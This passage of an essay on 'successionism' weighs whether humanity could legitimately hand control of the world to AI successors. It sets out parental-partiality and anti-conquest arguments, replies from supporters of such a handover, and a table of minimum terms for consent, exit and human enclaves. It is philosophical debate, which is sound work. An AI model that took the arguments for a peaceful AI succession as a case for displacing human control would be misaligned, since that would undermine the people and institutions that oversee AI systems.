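Some people would refuse even a handover that met every condition for consent, because they prefer their own kind. Parents would not let anyone replace their children with cleverer and kinder strangers, even if they don't believe their children matter more than other people's. A person can feel the same way about humanity, and would then consider proof that AIs were happier or wiser than humans irrelevant.

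Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Elon Musk a "specieist" in 2015 for preferring humans to digital life. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), Scott Alexander responds by imagining an advanced alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are presumably conscious and have hopes of their own, yet he bets that even Page would want humans to fight back. He adds that it would be strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out.

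Alexander bases this resistance on rights to life, liberty and property, not on species. He says he would be most willing to accept AI replacing humans if it happened without force. His argument gives dissenters a strong case against conquest but a weaker one against a peaceful handover that left them their land.

Successionists can answer people who prefer their own kind by pointing out that people already love adopted children and animals, so they might come to love an AI successor. They can also point out that this preference has excused a great deal of cruelty to outsiders. In a discussion of *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, a commenter responded to a comparison between replacing humanity and replacing a forest with plastic plants. The commenter said that a plastic forest would obviously be worse, that people should try to imagine one that was truly better, and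 that most local forests in the United States have changed a great deal through several cycles of logging.

The successionist answer most relevant to enclaves is that partiality has limits. Parents may favour their own child but may not stop strangers from having children. By this reasoning, people who prefer humans are entitled to keep a human community going, such as in an enclave, but can't forbid everyone else to live with AIs.

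Dissenters could answer with a different comparison, in which the neighbours take over a family's house and offer the family the cottage in the garden. The family is entitled to object however comfortable the cottage is. The two comparisons differ on whether people now alive hold control of the world in common, as a family holds its house, or nobody in particular has a claim to it.

### Minimum terms

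People who justify a handover by saying that dissenters can opt out have to ensure that opting out is possible in practice. Dissenters who appeal to consent also take on obligations to people inside and outside their enclave.

| Term | Whose argument implies it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice years ahead, with a known closing date for the first round | Supporters | Staying counts as agreeing only if people know about the choice |
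| Room for everyone who wants to go, with help to move and safe passage from every country | Supporters | Otherwise some of those who stayed could not have left |
| A new chance to choose at adulthood | Supporters | Children could not answer the first time |
| Supplies that keep life at least as good as it was before the handover | Supporters | They say that leavers lose nothing they were entitled to |
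| Independent trustees for people who cannot choose, and protection for animals | Both | Neither side can rely on their consent |
| A waiting period before any permanent alteration | Supporters | People who change their minds need to be able to go back |
| A fair vote first, then a trial period that people can end | Dissenters | They claim a share in the decision and a chance to correct it |
| Acceptance of a fair result | Dissenters | A right to a say is not a right to win |
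| Freedom to leave the enclave | Dissenters | They object to governing people against their will |
| No veto over how people outside live | Dissenters | They ask others to respect a way of life they don't share |

The sides would disagree most about whether a vote is needed. Supporters of the exit argument think a good enough exit makes a vote unnecessary, since anyone who objects can leave. Dissenters think the winners of a vote owe the losers an exit, and that offering one doesn't entitle anyone to skip the vote.
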